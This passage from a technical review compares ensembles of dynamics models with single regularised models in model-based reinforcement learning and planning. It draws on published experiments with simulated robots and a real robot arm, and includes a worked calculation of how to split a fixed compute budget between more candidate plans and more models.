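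The cross-entropy method also averages out some of the noise, because each iteration pools dozens of elite candidates that probably drew different members. But it selects the elites by score, so candidates with lucky draws are more likely to be chosen.

### How many models are enough

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) varied the ensemble size while keeping the data and the planner fixed. For each of five simulated tasks, they recorded 500 episodes from an agent at five stages of its training, so the data ranged from random movement to near-optimal behaviour. They trained networks on these data and planned with a version of the cross-entropy method, whose settings they had tuned on the true simulator. Each rollout used the same ensemble member throughout, and the planner averaged the rewards.

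The benefit of an ensemble depended on the task and the type of network. With deterministic networks, an ensemble doubled the reward for catching a ball in a cup. It raised the reward by at most 20% on the cart-pole, finger-spinning and walking tasks, which made little visible difference to the behaviour. With probabilistic networks, ensembles did significantly better than a single network on all of these tasks except the cart-pole. A single network never failed completely on these four tasks. Every learned model failed on a fifth task, making a humanoid stand, where the planner found actions that made the simulated robot float in mid-air.

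The gain was marginal beyond five members. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar limit on four offline tasks, where three models did better than one, but five and seven did about as well as three. That method uses its dynamics models to learn a representation, not to plan. One would expect gains to level off when members have correlated errors. But EfficientTDMPC's gains were still growing at eight heads, so five is not a general limit.

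Lutter and colleagues had between one and five hours of varied data per task. That much data leaves little epistemic uncertainty to average over, so their results are a weak test of the main argument for averaging. An ensemble might help more when data are scarce.

Lutter and colleagues also conclude that ensembles are not enough to prevent model exploitation. On the ball-in-cup task, the learned models correctly simulated collisions between ball and cup for recorded action sequences, but during planning the search still found actions that sent the simulated ball through the bottom of the cup. They suggest training the model against the planner.

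Deterministic networks trained to predict only one step ahead did worse than probabilistic ones, as Chua and colleagues had found with PETS. But they matched or outperformed the probabilistic networks when trained to predict three to five steps ahead, using their own predictions as inputs. Multi-step training takes more computation, but it doesn't add to the computation needed for each decision. On the finger and ball-in-cup tasks, multi-step training was necessary for a high reward.

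Lutter and colleagues note that the computation for training and planning grows linearly with the number of ensemble members. They leave to future work whether the gains would remain with a fixed amount of computation.

### One model with a smoother value function

In *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for the success of ensembles that does not involve better predictions or averaging at decision time. They studied MBPO, which trains a policy and a value function on simulated transitions from an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks. On a simulated humanoid, this ensemble led to much better policies than a single deterministic network, although their prediction errors were similar.

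The main difference was in the value functions. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the steepest rate at which its output can change with its input. It limits how much an error in the predicted next state $\hat s'$ can distort the estimated value:

$$|V(\hat s')-V(s')|\;\le\;L\,\|\hat s'-s'\|$$

The value function trained with the ensemble had a much smaller Lipschitz constant $L$ than the one trained with a single deterministic model. If the predicted state is off by 0.1, the value can be off by up to 5 when $L$ is 50, but only by up to 0.5 when $L$ is 5.

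Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the variety in the ensemble's predictions. For the same state and action, different members predict slightly different next states, and each network adds its own predicted noise. Training the value function on all of these states smooths out narrow peaks. Suppose the estimated value is 10 within a band 0.1 wide and 0 outside it. If the predicted states are spread evenly over a range of width 1 that contains the band, the average value is 1, so a model error that lands in the band has little influence.

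Too much smoothing leaves the value function unable to represent real differences between states. In a test on balancing an inverted pendulum, limits on $L$ between 1,000 and 4,000 worked best.

If smoothing is what matters, a single model should do as well once something else smooths the value function. Zheng and colleagues tried two methods:

- Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer of the value network can stretch its input, which bounds the slope everywhere.
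- Robust regularisation searches near each training state for the point where the value differs most, and penalises the squared difference. It smooths the function only around states that occur in training.

They tested robust regularisation and spectral normalisation on five simulated robots, with eight random seeds each. With robust regularisation, a single deterministic model matched or outperformed the seven-member ensemble on all five. On the humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as much interaction with the environment. Spectral normalisation helped little on the three harder robots (Walker, Ant and the humanoid), probably because it also flattens the value function where it should be steep.

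The table shows training times for 200,000 steps of interaction.

| Dynamics model | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| One deterministic network | 29.6 h | 34.0 h |
| One network with robust regularisation | 45.4 h | 48.3 h |
| One network with spectral normalisation | 54.2 h | 57.1 h |
| Seven probabilistic networks | 60.0 h | 62.3 h |

Robust regularisation took 76% to 78% as long as the ensemble. Seven networks took only about twice as long as one, presumably because much of the time goes into training the policy and the value function, which every version requires.

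Two features of the set-up favoured the single model. Zheng and colleagues chose the regularisation strength separately for each robot. They also limited simulated rollouts to one step in every environment, so errors could not accumulate. An ensemble might have a larger advantage in longer rollouts.

Another result fits the explanation less well. On Walker, replacing the search for the worst nearby point with a random nearby point did only slightly better than an unregularised single model and far worse than robust regularisation. If scattering the predicted states were enough, random perturbations should have helped more. However, the test does not rule out smoothing as the cause, because these perturbations had the same size everywhere, while an ensemble scatters its predictions most where its members disagree.

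### What smoothing can and cannot explain

A smoother value function cannot explain the results of PETS, because PETS has no value function and adds up predicted rewards instead. Lutter and colleagues also planned without a value function, so the ensemble that doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task must have helped in another way, either by cancelling errors or by making the planner consider several possible outcomes.

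Smoothing is a more plausible explanation for EfficientTDMPC. Training on the predictions of four dynamics heads may have made its value function smoother, which could account for part of the 22% gain. Smoothing might also explain why Infoprop-Dyna was sometimes unstable when its simulated data became more accurate.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a single regularised model gives no measure of disagreement. An uncertainty penalty or a stopping rule like Infoprop's would therefore need another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

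### Comparisons at equal computation

A simple calculation shows when averaging could be worth its cost. Suppose that the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that each model misjudges each candidate independently, with an error of standard deviation $\sigma$. A planner that scores $N$ candidates with $m$ models each and picks the best average gets an expected true value of

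$$\frac{e_N}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/m}}$$

where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The table compares three ways to spend 400 rollouts.

| Model error $\sigma$ | 400 candidates, 1 model | 80 candidates, 5 models | 20 candidates, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **2.65** | 2.37 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 2.10 | **2.22** | 1.82 |
| 2 | 1.33 | **1.81** | 1.70 |

If the model is accurate, evaluating more candidates is better than using more models. Five models are slightly better if the model's errors are as large as the differences between the plans, and clearly better if the errors are larger. Twenty models are never the best choice in this table. Correlated errors reduce the ensemble's advantage. At a correlation of 0.5, five models score 1.92 in the middle row, below the single model's 2.10. The calculation covers a single round of search, whereas real planners search repeatedly.

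The equal-budget comparison that Lutter and colleagues called for still seems to be missing for learned ensembles. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) includes a compute-matched comparison, but it compares one network that samples several possible futures with one that predicts a single future. The sampled futures represent what the camera has not yet seen, not different hypotheses about the dynamics.

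Dierking and colleagues come closest. They used a physics simulator to control a real robot arm and fixed the number of simulated rollouts, so each additional hypothesis about the world left fewer candidate actions. In one task the arm struck a puck that had to slide to a target. Where the puck stops depends strongly on friction, and the arm cannot correct the puck's course after striking it.

When the planner used 4,000 candidates and a single friction value that was far too low or far too high, the puck missed by a wide margin. With 400 candidates and ten friction values spread between those extremes, the planner did only slightly better. It improved significantly when it also learned from each strike, by comparing the path predicted under each friction value with the puck's actual path and giving more weight to the values that predicted it better. Once a narrow range stood out, the planner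 halved the number of friction values, drew new ones from that range and doubled the number of candidates.

Narrowing down the friction therefore helped more than averaging over a wide range of values. The comparison leaves out a planner with one well-estimated friction value, so it does not show whether averaging beats a good single model. The simulator's physical laws were also right and only its friction was wrong, while a learned network can be wrong in many more ways.

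In a second task, the arm pushed a T-shaped block towards a moving target and often hid the block from the camera. The hypotheses were possible positions of the block. In 20 trials on the real robot, planning with 16 possible positions and 600 candidates for each worked better than planning with one estimated position and 9,600 candidates. In simulation, averaging the costs also consistently worked better than CVaR, the rule that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

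Uncertainty about mass and friction, by contrast, had little effect on pushing. The planner replanned ten times per second, so it could correct small errors before they accumulated. Performance suffered mainly when the assumed values were extremely wrong or replanning was slower. Dierking and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of dynamics hypotheses may be useful when a parameter is both poorly known and important for the outcome, but that feedback can limit its benefit even then. They recommend starting with enough candidates and adding further hypotheses only after a measurable failure justifies the extra computation.
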